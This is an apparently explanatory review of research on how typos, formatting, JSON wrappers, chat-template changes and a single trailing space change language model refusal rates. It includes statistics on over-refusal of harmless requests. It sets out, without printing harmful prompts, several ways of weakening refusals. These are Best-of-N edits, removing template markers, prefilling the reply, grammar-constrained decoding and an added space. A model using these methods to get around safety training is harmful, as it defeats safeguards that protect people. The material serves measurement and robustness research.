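# How typos, capitalization, formatting and random character changes alter language model refusals

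## What a refusal rate measures and what counts as a surface change

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece based on the text before it. Companies that offer such models to the public train them to decline certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. A reply that declines is a refusal. Whether a model refuses depends on more than what the request means. It may decline a request as first typed but answer it after a misspelling, a change of capitals or a new layout, and sometimes the reverse happens. Researchers call such changes surface perturbations, or simply edits, and each edited version of a prompt is a variant.

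Most of these edits occur in ordinary typing. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) cites an estimate that over 40% of what people type into language models contains typing or grammatical errors. But someone who wants a harmful answer can easily make the same edits on purpose, send many variants, and keep whichever one works. The effect is hard to measure because a model's reply to the same prompt can differ from one try to the next.

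### One test, from prompt to label

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 unedited harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each per model. The requests came from two public collections, with duplicates removed. *HarmBench*, by Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), holds 510 behaviours that the team wrote to violate laws or widely held norms, 400 of them in text alone. AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues published in 2023 alongside an early automated attack, holds 520 unsafe requests.

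The software first places the prompt inside a chat template, a set of fixed markers that show where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company behind a widely used library for running models, explains that every chat model only continues a sequence of tokens. A token is the unit of text, often a piece of a word, that a model reads and writes. The markers turn this sequence into a conversation by labeling each message with a role, such as user or assistant, and the expected format differs from model to model. The software then splits the whole text into tokens. A typo can already change the input at this step, because a misspelled word may split into different tokens than the correct word would.

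The model gives every possible next token a score. The software divides the scores by a number called the temperature, converts them into probabilities and draws one token at random using those probabilities. Suppose only two tokens are possible, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer, and the refusal token scores two points higher. The software draws the refusal token about 88% of the time at temperature 1 and about 98% of the time at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0 it skips the draw and always takes the most likely token, which researchers call greedy decoding. The seed is the number that starts the random number generator used for the draws. Larsen used four temperatures from 0 to 1 with five seeds each, which gave 20 responses per prompt, and limited each response to 512 tokens.

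Finally a judge, which may be a classifier, another language model or a person, reads the response and labels it. Larsen's judges were two language models, and the label was one of three:

- refusal, where the model declines or redirects the user towards safety;
- partial compliance, where it gives limited information with caveats or warnings;
- compliance, where it directly answers the harmful request.

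Several steps in this chain involve chance. The model draws each token at random. Setting the temperature to 0 removes that draw, but responses can still vary, probably because of tiny rounding differences in the hardware's arithmetic. Across five greedy runs, Larsen got identical text for 73.4% of prompts from Llama 3.1 8B (Meta, 2024) but for only 17.6% from Qwen 2.5 7B (Alibaba, 2024). Decoding randomness is variation in the response to an identical prompt, from either cause. The judge adds some noise too, because it occasionally gives different labels to identical text. If the experimenter picks edits at random, that choice is another source of variation.

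### What the label covers

The refusal rate is the share of responses in which the model declines, but research teams differ in what they count as declining. *XSTest* (2023), a set of prompts for finding models that refuse too much, counts a reply as a full refusal if it only offers alternatives, as when a user asks about smashing a piñata and the model proposes decorating it. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) also instructs its judge to count a polite redirection as a refusal. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) requires an explicit statement that the model cannot or will not do the task, so it would probably count the piñata reply as an answer.

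Partial compliance is even harder to classify, because many benchmarks have only two labels. When Larsen used three labels, 24.9% of prompts received more than one label across the 20 responses, on average over the four models. Counting partial answers as compliance cut that to 17.8%, and counting them as refusals cut it to 11.4%. The two-label figures match the usual meaning of a flip, which is a change between refusal and compliance for the same underlying request. Mazeika and colleagues found that the limit on response length, in tokens, could also shift success rates by up to 30% under older judges that looked for set phrases. Refusal rates from different papers may therefore differ even when the models behave the same way.

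### One attempt and many attempts

An attempt is one prompt sent and one response graded. For a given request, model and procedure there is some chance that a single attempt yields a harmful response, and this is the per-attempt probability, p. If attempts are independent, the chance that all N of them fail is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one harmful response is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Averaging that over all the requests in a test gives the attack success rate at N, or ASR@N: the share of harmful requests for which at least one of N attempts yields a harmful response. The remainder, the share that the model still refuses after N attempts, is the survival. (Partial answers have to go on one side or the other here too.)

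Suppose two models each refuse 180 of the same 200 harmful prompts in one run, a refusal rate of 90%. The first model always answers the same 20 prompts and refuses the rest. The second has a 10% chance of answering any prompt, so it would probably answer a different set in another run. A single run isn't enough to tell the two models apart.

A second run would distinguish the two models. The first model answers the same 20 prompts again, while the second answers about 20 prompts, only about two of which it answered in the first run. After 20 attempts per prompt, the first model has still answered only 10% of the prompts at least once. The second has a 0.9^20 chance, about 12%, of refusing a given prompt all 20 times, so it has answered about 88% of the prompts at least once, or about 176 of the 200.

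| Attempts per prompt | First model, answered at least once | Second model, answered at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 10% | 41% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 20 | 10% | 88% |
| 50 | 10% | 99.5% |

These two models are the extremes because 1 − (1 − p)^N rises steeply while p is small and then flattens. For a fixed average p, repeated attempts get answers to the most prompts when p is the same for every prompt, and to the fewest when p is 100% for a few prompts and zero for the rest. A model that answers 10% of attempts on average is therefore expected to answer between 10% and 88% of prompts at least once in 20 independent attempts. Where it falls in that range depends on how the per-attempt probabilities are distributed across prompts, which an average refusal rate doesn't show.

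Real models fall somewhere in between. In Larsen's test of Llama 3.1 8B, 68% of prompts received the same label all 20 times and 32% changed label at least once. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found something closer to the imaginary pair, although they tested Llama 2 chat models from 2023. They sent 100 harmful prompts under 49 decoding settings and collected 49 responses per prompt for each setting. The average success rate of a single attempt stayed near 0.2 in nearly all settings and changed only at the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature. Raising the temperature lowered the probability of success per attempt for many prompts, but it raised that probability from practically zero to slightly above zero for more prompts, and a prompt with even a small chance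 per attempt often succeeds at least once in 49.

The same team used this to challenge a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2, with reported success rates of 0.89 and 0.31. The first attack had 392 responses per request to choose from, and the second had one. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 392 attempts yield at least one success about 98% of the time, so the gap is little evidence of which attack is better. Comparisons involving Best-of-N, which sends N randomly edited variants of a request and counts a success if any one gets an answer, also depend on the number of attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that random edits did worse than a rival attack at one attempt but better by fifteen attempts.

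The notation is also easy to misread. *The Great Pretender* (2026) attaches a number to the success rate that sets how strict a repeat test a prompt has to pass, so the rate falls as the number grows, whereas ASR@N can only rise. Mazeika and colleagues define the success rate over single greedy responses, with no repeats.

### Which changes are surface changes

A surface perturbation changes the characters or layout of a prompt but leaves its meaning recognizable to a human reader. The smallest perturbations are character edits: typos, changes of case or punctuation, and scrambling, which shuffles letters within words. David and colleagues study the mistakes people make when typing in a hurry, such as hitting a neighbouring key, dropping the space after a comma or ending a question with a full stop. They test a light level, which averages 3.3 character edits per message, and a heavy level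 with a typo in every second word, which they treat as a stress test rather than an example of normal typing.

Wrappers add text or formatting around a request without changing its words. The request might appear under a markdown heading, inside a code block, or as the value of a field in JSON, a format programs use to exchange data.

Layout changes affect either the text of the prompt or the chat template around it. Completion-style text presents the request as the opening of a document for the model to continue, instead of a question for it to answer. An altered template drops, changes or repeats the markers around the message. According to *chat templates*, part of the manual for the common testing tool lm-evaluation-harness, the prompt format controls the textual layout, and the chat template then adds the model's special tokens. Anyone with a chat window can change the prompt format,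 but changing the template usually takes control over the raw input. It can also happen by accident, since Hugging Face warns that some software adds special tokens a second time, which hurts the model's performance.

All of these edits must leave the prompt's intent unchanged. David and colleagues call an edit intent-preserving if a human reader takes the edited and clean prompts to express the same intent, and behaviour-preserving if the model's response stays the same. The edits of interest preserve intent but change the response. To check their own edits, they used a language model to judge 594 pairs of responses to clean and edited prompts. It found intent preserved in 94.6% of pairs and the responses equivalent in 76.6%. This check doesn't quite match their definition of intent-preserving, because the judge assessed whether the tested model had understood both prompts alike, not whether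 a person would.

A surface edit keeps the words of a request, while a paraphrase may change them. Both can preserve the intent, so unchanged intent is not enough to tell them apart. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) defines a paraphrase as a new text with exactly the same entities, events and actions, in words that may differ. After an edit, a copy editor could recover the original by fixing the spelling or removing the wrapper. Completion-style text is a borderline case, because turning a question into the start of a document often takes some rewording. Some benchmarks mix the two kinds of change. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) applies 20 "linguistic mutations" to 440 unsafe instructions. The list in *PsychoSafe* (2026) shows that these include misspellings, slang, role play, appeals to authority, translation into Tamil or French, and Morse code. Slang and translation change the words, an appeal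 to authority adds an argument, and few readers would recognize a request in Morse. Only the misspellings are a surface change in the sense used here, so an average over the whole set is very weak evidence about typos.

Edits can also change responses in either direction. Among 294 pairs of responses to malicious prompts, David and colleagues counted 27 flips, 15 towards compliance and 12 towards refusal. Because these nearly cancel, the overall refusal rate would shift by only about one percentage point, although roughly one pair in eleven flipped. This is a good reason to compare responses request by request.

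An edit can also make a model refuse a harmless request, which a test that contains only harmful prompts cannot detect. *XSTest* measures such over-refusal with 250 safe prompts that look sensitive and 200 unsafe ones for contrast, but it does not edit them. David and colleagues edited harmless prompts and found that, under the heavy dose of typos, only half of Llama 3.1 8B's responses remained equivalent to the originals. A new refusal would count as not equivalent, but so would a shallower or simply different answer, and they tracked the direction of flips only for the malicious prompts.

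## How single typos, case changes and punctuation edits move refusals

Some of the most direct evidence on ordinary typos comes from an appendix by David and colleagues, who mainly study classifiers that read a model's internal state and counted flips as a side check. They used 50 harmful requests from HarmBench and 50 harmless ones from OpenOrca, a public collection of instructions. They gave three small open models each request clean, with the light dose of typing errors and with the heavy dose. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B (Alibaba) and Gemma 4 E4B (Google).

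Each model gave one greedy response to each version of a prompt, with a limit of 200 tokens for Llama and Gemma and 1,024 for Qwen3, which reasons at length before it answers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared the response to each edited prompt with the response to the clean one. It judged whether the model had interpreted the request the same way and whether the two responses matched in content, depth and the decision to refuse. The judge refused to grade one biosecurity prompt, which left 49 harmful requests. Testing these on three models at two doses gave 294 pairs of responses.

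### Net and gross change

Suppose an edit turns *a* refusals into answers and *b* answers into refusals, out of *n* requests. Comparing the refusal rates before and after the edit gives only the net change in the answer rate, (a − b)/n. The gross change, the share of requests that flipped in either direction, is (a + b)/n. Among these 294 pairs, 15 flipped towards compliance and 12 towards refusal, so the net change is about 1% and the gross change is 9.2%.

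A split of 15 to 12 is no evidence of a general tilt towards compliance. If each flip were a fair coin toss, a split at least this uneven would come up about 70% of the time. But a person who sends one misspelled request cares about the outcome of that request, not about the average. (Some of the flips may be decoding noise, because the test had no second run of the clean prompts.)

An edit can change the outcomes of many requests without changing the overall refusal rate, and the maximum number depends on the starting rate. For example, a model might refuse 180 of 200 harmful requests and answer the other 20. If an edit turns nine refusals into answers and nine answers into refusals, the refusal rate is still 90%, although 18 outcomes changed. At most 40 outcomes could change without affecting this rate, because only 20 answers can become refusals, and each must be offset by a refusal that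 becomes an answer. If the model initially refused half of the requests, all 200 outcomes could change and the rate would stay the same.

An average can also hide which requests are fragile. Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, collected about 65 malicious requests that two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, refused as first written, and made 25 variants of each. The variants changed the framing or scope of the request, so the rates are weak evidence about typos, but they still show how flips can cluster. GPT-4o flipped, giving at least a partial answer, on 4.4% of variants, and GPT-4.1 on 5.3%. If every request had the same chance of flipping, about 67% and 74% of requests would have flipped at least once in 25 variants. The actual shares were 28% and 32%, so the flips came from a minority of requests. Requests for ransomware text flipped most often, on 16% of variants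 for GPT-4o and 24% for GPT-4.1, while requests for malware code never flipped. Because the models had refused every original request, flips could only go towards compliance, so the study can't measure a net change.

### Light and heavy typos

David and colleagues report that the flips towards compliance were concentrated under the heavy dose, where every second word has a typo, and give rates of 20% for Llama, 16% for Gemma and 8% for Qwen3. These rates are hard to square with the total. Out of 49 requests per model they come to 10, 8 and 4 flips, or 22 altogether, but the whole test had only 15 flips towards compliance. The percentages probably count flips in both directions. (They might instead be shares of a smaller group, such as the requests that each model refused when clean.)

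If the flip rates count changes in both directions, heavy typos flipped about 22 of 147 pairs (15%) and light typos flipped about 5 of 147 (3%). Heavy typos could then have had a larger net effect than the pooled change of one point. At least seven of the 22 heavy-typo flips must have been towards refusal, so at most 15 were towards compliance. Heavy typos therefore led to a net increase of at most eight answers in 147, or about five points.

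The published rates also show how many responses to harmful requests changed in any way, and how often the model misunderstood the request:

| Model | Responses changed, light typos | Responses changed, heavy typos | Requests misunderstood, heavy typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 of 49 | 18 of 49 | 1 of 49 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6 of 49 | 12 of 49 | 4 of 49 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 7 of 49 | 18 of 49 | 7 of 49 |

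A model might answer a heavily misspelled request only because it misreads the request as something harmless. Misreading can explain at most one of Llama's flips under heavy typos, since Llama misunderstood only one of the 49 requests, but it could explain most of Gemma's, since Gemma misunderstood seven.

Across both doses, 70 responses to harmful requests changed. Of these, 27 switched between refusal and compliance, and the other 43 differed in content or depth.

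Some flips towards compliance may also be fairly mild. In one example from the appendix, Llama refuses outright to answer a question about getting into a guarded government building. When the question contains heavy typos, Llama still declines to help but then describes the building's security measures in general terms. David and colleagues treat this as a bypass of the model's safety training, but it would probably count as partial compliance under a three-label scheme like Larsen's.

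There is much better evidence on how the typo rate affects harmless tasks. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tested 18 open models in 12 languages, with typo rates from about one per ten words to seven per ten. Accuracy fell steadily as the rate rose. The Qwen models dropped from just over 50 to around 45 on a reading test at the lowest rate, and from around 40 to around 27 on mathematical word problems at the highest. Zhao and colleagues didn't measure refusals, but their results suggest that a model that complies with a heavily misspelled harmful request may give a worse answer, which a judge that only checks for compliance would miss.

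Researchers have found that models cope better with realistic typos, which follow the keyboard layout and typing habits, than with random character changes, possibly because the models saw many real typos in training. Refusal tests that use random character edits may therefore overstate the effect of everyday typos.

### Misspellings in SORRY-Bench

*SORRY-Bench* is the main older source on misspellings alone. It tested eight models, all released by mid-2024, on 440 unsafe requests, both in their original wording and with misspellings. The misspellings mostly caused small changes in the share of requests answered.

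| Model | Answered, original wording | Change with misspellings, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 18% | +12 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22% | +8 |
| GPT-4o | 30% | +5 |
| Mistral 7B | 67% | +2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% | +1 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 68% | +1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16% | 0 |
| Vicuna 7B | 35% | −2 |

The average change is a rise of about three points. By comparison, a persuasive rewrite that makes a logical appeal added between 11 and 67 points on the same models.

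The team sampled responses at a temperature of 0.7, so part of each difference is due to chance. If the two sets of responses were independent samples, a difference between two rates on 440 requests would have a margin of error of five or six points. Only the increases for Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B clearly exceed that. The true margin is probably somewhat narrower because both sets use the same requests.

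GPT-4 wrote the misspelled versions from a few examples, so the number of typos isn't fixed and some of the wording may have changed too. The judge, a small model the team trained on human labels, compared each response with the original request, so the typos couldn't cause it to misread what the user wanted.

All eight figures are net changes. Gemma 7B's rise of 12 points means that at least 12% of requests flipped. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 16% of the original requests, so its net change of zero is consistent with anything from no flips to flips on about 32% of requests, half in each direction.

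*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and several small open models, but averaged the results for misspellings with those for five other writing styles, including slang, technical terms and role play. Across the six styles, the answer rate rose from 17.0% to 19.3% for GPT-5.5, from 18.2% to 19.9% for Sonnet 5 and from 23.2% to 23.6% for Opus 4.8. Among the small models, Qwen 2.5 1.5B had the largest increase, from 13.1% to 24.1%.

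The average doesn't show the size of the misspelling effect, but the results do set an upper limit on it for GPT-5.5. Of the benchmark's 20 rewrites, slang got the most answers from that model, nine points above the original wording, so misspellings can't have added more than nine points. The Claude results give no useful limit because their highest rates, near 58%, came from logical appeals.

The smaller changes are weak evidence of an effect. Latif and colleagues caution that they may not have decoded and judged the original requests exactly as they did the rewrites. They also ran another model, OLMo 3 7B, twice at the same greedy setting, and its unsafe rate on the original requests was 3.0% and then 3.9%. The choice of judge matters even more, since GPT-5.5's unsafe rate on the original requests was 17.0% with the benchmark's own judge and 3.4% with a different one.

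### Case and punctuation alone

Results that isolate the effect of capital letters or punctuation on refusals are hard to find. The light dose of edits used by David and colleagues can include neighbouring-key typos, a misplaced capital, a full stop in place of a question mark, and an added or missing full stop at the end. They report refusal flips for the whole bundle, so any one of these edits could be responsible. They tested several edits one at a time, but measured only the effect on the model's activations and on the classifiers that read them.

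Work on harmless questions comes closer to the design needed to study refusals. *perturber* (2026) describes a tool that applies one named kind of edit at a time and compares the result with the unchanged text. It lists twelve questions on which a plausible edit led a model to a wrong answer, three for each of four kinds of edit. These examples show that such edits can change a model's answer, but not how often they do. The tool doesn't fully separate case from punctuation, because the edit that drops the final punctuation mark also puts the first letters of sentences in lower case.

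Such a small edit can also change what a text means. Removing the apostrophe from "it's" produces a different English word, and French has many such pairs. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) builds a light and a heavy variant of each of 4,200 French inputs and screens out many of the edits that would create another common word. Refusal tests need the same check, because if a typo turns a harmful word into an innocent one, answering the edited request isn't a failure to refuse.

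### Harmless requests

David and colleagues found that light typos changed 15 of 150 responses to harmless requests, and heavy typos changed 54 of 150. Some of these changes were trivial. When a typo turned "France" into "Crance" in a question about the country's capital, Llama pointed out the likely mistake and then gave the right answer. The appendix doesn't report how many of the 69 changed responses were refusals.

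There may have been few refusals because general instructions rarely resemble requests a model would refuse. Needless refusals are more likely for safe requests that look dangerous, such as those in *XSTest*. A direct test would add typos to such requests and count new refusals and new answers separately. No published test of this kind has been found, so whether typos make models refuse harmless requests remains an open question.

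Research on needless refusals gives some reason to expect small edits to affect refusals, though not in a clear direction. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examines 2,390 conversations from an authorized cyber-defence competition, in which models refused 12.2% of requests. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", but only 11.2% of comparable requests without them. If models react to particular words, a typo in one of those words might prevent a needless refusal. It might also cause one by making an innocent request look like an attempt to get around a filter.

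## Markdown, code blocks, JSON wrappers and completion-style layouts

Unlike typos, wrappers leave the words of a request intact. A user can wrap the request itself or ask for the reply in a certain format, which the model may not follow. The software can also force the reply into a format by blocking every token that would break it, a method called constrained decoding.

A model that receives a request in a code block can still decline in an ordinary sentence. If the user asks for JSON, the model can decline by ignoring the format or by writing the refusal into one of the fields. Under constrained decoding, it can decline only if the permitted format has room for a refusal.

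### Early results on harmless tasks

Early studies of format sensitivity tested models from 2023 and measured accuracy, not refusals. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied only the layout of classification and multiple-choice questions: the capitalization of field labels, the punctuation after them, the line breaks and the numbering of the options. They tested Llama 2 and Falcon models on 53 tasks, using ten random layouts for each. The median gap in accuracy between a task's best and worst layout was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, for Llama 2 13B. These figures compare extremes, so they overstate the effect of a typical change, and testing more layouts can only widen the gaps.

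Layouts that worked well for one model often worked poorly for another. When one of Llama 2 13B and Llama 2 70B beat the other by at least two points in one layout, it lost by at least two points in a different layout 14% of the time.

Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, looked at individual answers on 11 harmless tasks, mostly labelling tasks such as detecting sarcasm. Asking for a specific output format changed at least 10% of the answers. Adding a single space at the end of the prompt changed more than 500 of GPT-3.5's 11,000 answers, or about 5%, though some of these changes may be decoding noise. Its accuracy moved only from 78.6% to 78.4%. Typos have a similar effect on refusals, changing more individual responses than the net change in the refusal rate shows.

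They also compared a prompt that asked for JSON with the same prompt plus an OpenAI setting that forces valid JSON. GPT-3.5's accuracy was 78.5% with the request alone and 73.2% with the setting on, so requested and forced formats need separate tests.

### Tool descriptions in JSON and in plain text

The best recent evidence on refusals comes from AI agents, which are language models connected to tools such as email or a web browser. The software usually describes each tool in a JSON schema, which lists the tool's name, its inputs and their types. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot but only 3% of the same requests as an agent. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format, because the agent version also gives the model a role, instructions and the ability to act.

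To isolate the effect of format, the team rewrote the tool descriptions as flat text, keeping the tools' names, purposes and inputs but dropping the brackets, nesting and type declarations. Four models then judged whether requests from AgentHarm, a benchmark of agent tasks, were safe to carry out, once with each version of the descriptions. Requests judged unsafe were refused. The benchmark has 176 harmful requests and 176 similar harmless ones. The paper reports refusal rates and overall accuracy, which can be used to calculate the share of harmless requests handled correctly.

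| Model | Harmful refused, JSON | Harmful refused, flat text | Harmless handled correctly, JSON | Harmless handled correctly, flat text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.2% | 72.2% | 100% | 86% |
| Qwen3 8B | 36.9% | 73.3% | 97% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 70.5% | 79.5% | 86% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.4% | 57.4% | 57% | 87% |

The average refusal rate rose from 45.0% with JSON to 70.6% with flat text, but most of that rise came from the two small open models. With flat text, GPT-5.4 mini refused fewer harmful requests but handled far more harmless ones correctly, which suggests that JSON had made it refuse too many requests of both kinds. Llama, by contrast, let almost everything through with JSON. Overall accuracy was higher with flat text for all four models, so the JSON descriptions seem to have made harmful and harmless requests harder to tell apart.

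The comparison is well matched, but the wrapper surrounds the tool descriptions and not the user's request. The models also gave a yes-or-no verdict in a separate step, which isn't quite the same as refusing in conversation.

The team used three open models to check whether length or content could explain the effect instead. They computed a refusal score from each model's activations, the numbers that represent the text inside the model, and measured how well the score separated harmful from harmless requests. On this measure 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Llama 3.1 8B the results were:

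- 0.93 for an ordinary chat;
- 0.92 for a chat with harmless padding as long as the agent's full input;
- 0.74 with JSON tool descriptions;
- 0.78 with the JSON kept but its meaningful words replaced by invented ones;
- 0.89 with flat descriptions.

Longer input therefore did little harm, and removing the meaning of the tool descriptions barely helped. Flat text recovered over three quarters of the lost separation in both Llama and Mistral 7B, but only about half in Qwen3 8B, so layout probably isn't the whole explanation. When the team shifted Llama's activations to cancel the average effect of the JSON format, it refused 47.5% of harmful requests, up from 5%. Pan and colleagues suggest that training on tool use teaches models to associate these schemas with taking action.

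There are few tests of simpler wrappers, such as a harmful request placed unchanged under a markdown heading or in a JSON field. A good test would also wrap harmless requests and compare both kinds with their unwrapped versions. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), which studies encoded prompts, illustrates why the comparison matters. A 99% refusal rate on harmless encoded prompts is a serious finding if the model refuses 10% of the same prompts in plain text, but unremarkable if it refuses 95% of them.

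### When the reply has to take a certain form

Requesting a particular output format often changes the task as well, most clearly when the request is for code. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) cites unpublished results for thirteen coding models, which refused almost all requests for written information on harmful topics but fewer of the matching requests for working code. The gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 points across models. A program that does damage differs from an explanation of how such programs work, so these figures don't measure the effect of putting the same content in a code block.

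Multiple-choice formatting can also suppress refusals. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. An answer letter emerged partway through the models' layers, and this suppressed the refusal that might otherwise have formed. A correct answer to the multiple-choice version didn't predict whether the model would refuse the open-ended version. But a single letter helps a user much less than a written explanation, so the two versions aren't equally harmful. The paper recommends reporting open-ended results alongside multiple-choice scores, which mainly measure a model's knowledge.

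Requiring a fixed reply format can also make refusals look like formatting errors. In *JudgeSense* (2026), Claude models judged whether documents about Covid were relevant to a query, and had to reply in a set format. Out of 1,000 calls, Claude Sonnet gave 583 verdicts, 249 refusals and 168 malformed replies. Counting the refusals as malformed would have given a format failure rate of 41.7%, but the rate among the calls Sonnet didn't refuse was 22.4%. Claude Opus refused 5.1% of the same prompts, and Claude Haiku refused none.

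The format may also affect the judge. *Style Over Substance* (2026) reports that wrappers around a reply can flip a safety judge's verdict even when the content stays the same. If a request for JSON changes the form of the reply, some apparent changes in refusal may come from the judge rather than the model. A judge that looks for set refusal phrases is especially likely to make mistakes, because a model might express a refusal as an empty field or an error code.

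### Decoding forced into a schema

According to *ExtractBench* (2026), the structured-output modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic convert the JSON schema into a grammar that limits which tokens the model can write at each step. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) notes that providers differ in how strictly they enforce a schema.

Suppose a model gives a 95% probability to a token that starts a prose refusal and 1% to the opening bracket that the schema requires. If the schema permits only the bracket, the software enforcing it removes every other token, and the bracket's probability becomes 100%. The model may still refuse later if the schema has a free-text field. If every field takes a number or one of a few fixed options, and none of the options means "declined", the model has no way to refuse.

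*Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (2026) links this risk to safety training, which mostly teaches models to refuse in ordinary sentences that a grammar may exclude.

Research on harmless tasks is more favourable to constrained decoding. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) offers a proof that it does not harm a model's output if the prompt and the expected format stay the same. In *The Format Tax* (2026), most of the loss in accuracy came from requesting a format rather than enforcing it. Six open models averaged 61.5% accuracy on reasoning tasks when they could answer freely and 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format such as JSON or LaTeX. Enforcing the format lowered accuracy to 55.7% but raised the share of validly formatted replies from 55.7% to 92.2%.

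These results don't carry over to refusals. A correct answer to a reasoning problem can always fit the required format, so the constraint only rules out other ways of writing it. But a refusal in prose doesn't fit the format, so the constraint blocks it however likely the model was to write it. A fair test would compare refusal rates for the same prompt and schema with enforcement on and off, and then repeat the comparison with a schema that lets the model decline.

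### How the chat template cues refusal

Completion-style text can affect refusals because a language model first learns to continue documents, where a question might precede an answer, another question or a set of forum replies. Developers later train the model on conversations. The safety examples in that training use the chat template, so a harmful request is followed by the markers that close the user's message, and then by a refusal. The closing markers become part of the pattern that leads to a refusal. Without them, the input looks more like an ordinary document, and the model shifts back towards plain text prediction.

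Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, gave three older models the same harmful requests from AdvBench with and without the closing markers that follow the user's message. Without the markers, the refusal rate fell from 100% to 85.3% for Llama 2 7B, from 98.0% to 81.3% for Qwen2 7B and from 96.0% to 58.9% for Llama 3 8B.

In *ChatBug*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) made larger changes to the template. They sent every AdvBench request with all the special markers removed or with another model's template. The table shows the share of replies that a safety classifier labelled harmful, with both results where they tried two replacement templates.

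| Model | Normal template | No markers | Another template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3.7% | 40.4% | 37.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.9% | 55.6% | 4.6%, 9.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 12.7% | 0.0%, 3.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 1.5%, 0.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 76.9% | 77.7% |

Removing the markers increased harmful replies in every model, while the wrong template had little effect on the two Llama models and made Mistral safer. Refusals in these three models seem to depend on some sign of a conversation, but not on the exact markers used in training. That explanation doesn't fit Vicuna and GPT-3.5, where the wrong template increased harmful replies about as much as removing the markers did.

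Removing the markers leaves the request unchanged but may change the task, because the model then has little to indicate that someone is asking it for anything. A simple search for refusal phrases found none in 90.6% of Vicuna's replies, yet the classifier judged only 40.4% harmful. Many of the others may have just continued the text, neither refusing nor helping.

Jiang and colleagues also tested prompts in which the user supplies the opening words of the model's reply. This raised the rate of harmful replies much further, to between 84% and 94% for Llama 3 8B. It also worked on Claude and Gemini models of the time, whose interfaces did not allow users to change the markers themselves. A supplied opening changes the content of the prompt as well as its layout, because it adds words that agree to the request.

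More recent results are similar. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026) found that Google's Gemma 4 E2B refused 65 of 75 biology prompts with its proper template and none without it. This 87-point drop overstates the loss of safety, partly because the prompts included harmless questions. The audit reports false-positive rates of 83% to 87% on harmless biology, so some of the lost refusals were probably needless. The figures also count refusals rather than harmful answers, so a model that only continued the text would be counted as refusing nothing.

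Developers can accidentally weaken the template's effect. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 chat models on harmless data such as math word problems. Safety fell with every prompt template, but the models were generally safer with templates that contained the chat markers than with plain-text ones.

Few ordinary users can change the template, so the results for missing markers apply mostly to developers and people who run open models themselves. Completion-style text inside an intact template is easier to produce, but separate measurements of its effect on refusals are harder to find.

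### One trailing space

A single extra character can reduce refusals if it falls where the reply begins. In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024) added one space after the end of the chat template and sent 100 AdvBench requests to open models of the time. The share of replies without a refusal rose from 3% to 100% for Vicuna 7B, from 36% to 100% for Guanaco 7B, from 8% to 62% for ChatGLM 6B and from 21% to 58% for Mistral 7B.

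Some models showed little or no effect. Llama 2 stayed at 0%, and Llama 3 8B went from 0% to 3%. MPT 7B went from 15% to 21%, which could be chance with 100 requests. Falcon 7B rose from 73% to 84%, but it had rarely refused in the first place. Lin and colleagues counted any reply without a refusal phrase as harmful, and this method matched a manual check on 74 of 80 replies.

The explanation lies in how the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, handles spaces. It usually joins a space to the word after it, so a space rarely appears as a token of its own. In a sample of 10,000 web documents, the token that most often followed a lone space was a number. Lin and colleagues suggest that a model which has just read a lone space therefore tends to begin a numbered list, and a list of steps is a natural way to answer a harmful request. In support of this, none of the models began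 their replies with a number under the normal template, but many did after the added space.

Llama 2 behaved differently because it normally writes a space as the first token of its reply. When a space was already there, the model continued with words. To test this, the team trained one copy of Vicuna on 1,000 ordinary examples and another on the same examples with a space in front of each reply. Adding a space led the first copy to give harmful replies to 99% of requests and the second to 23%. Adding punctuation marks instead could still get past the second copy's refusals.

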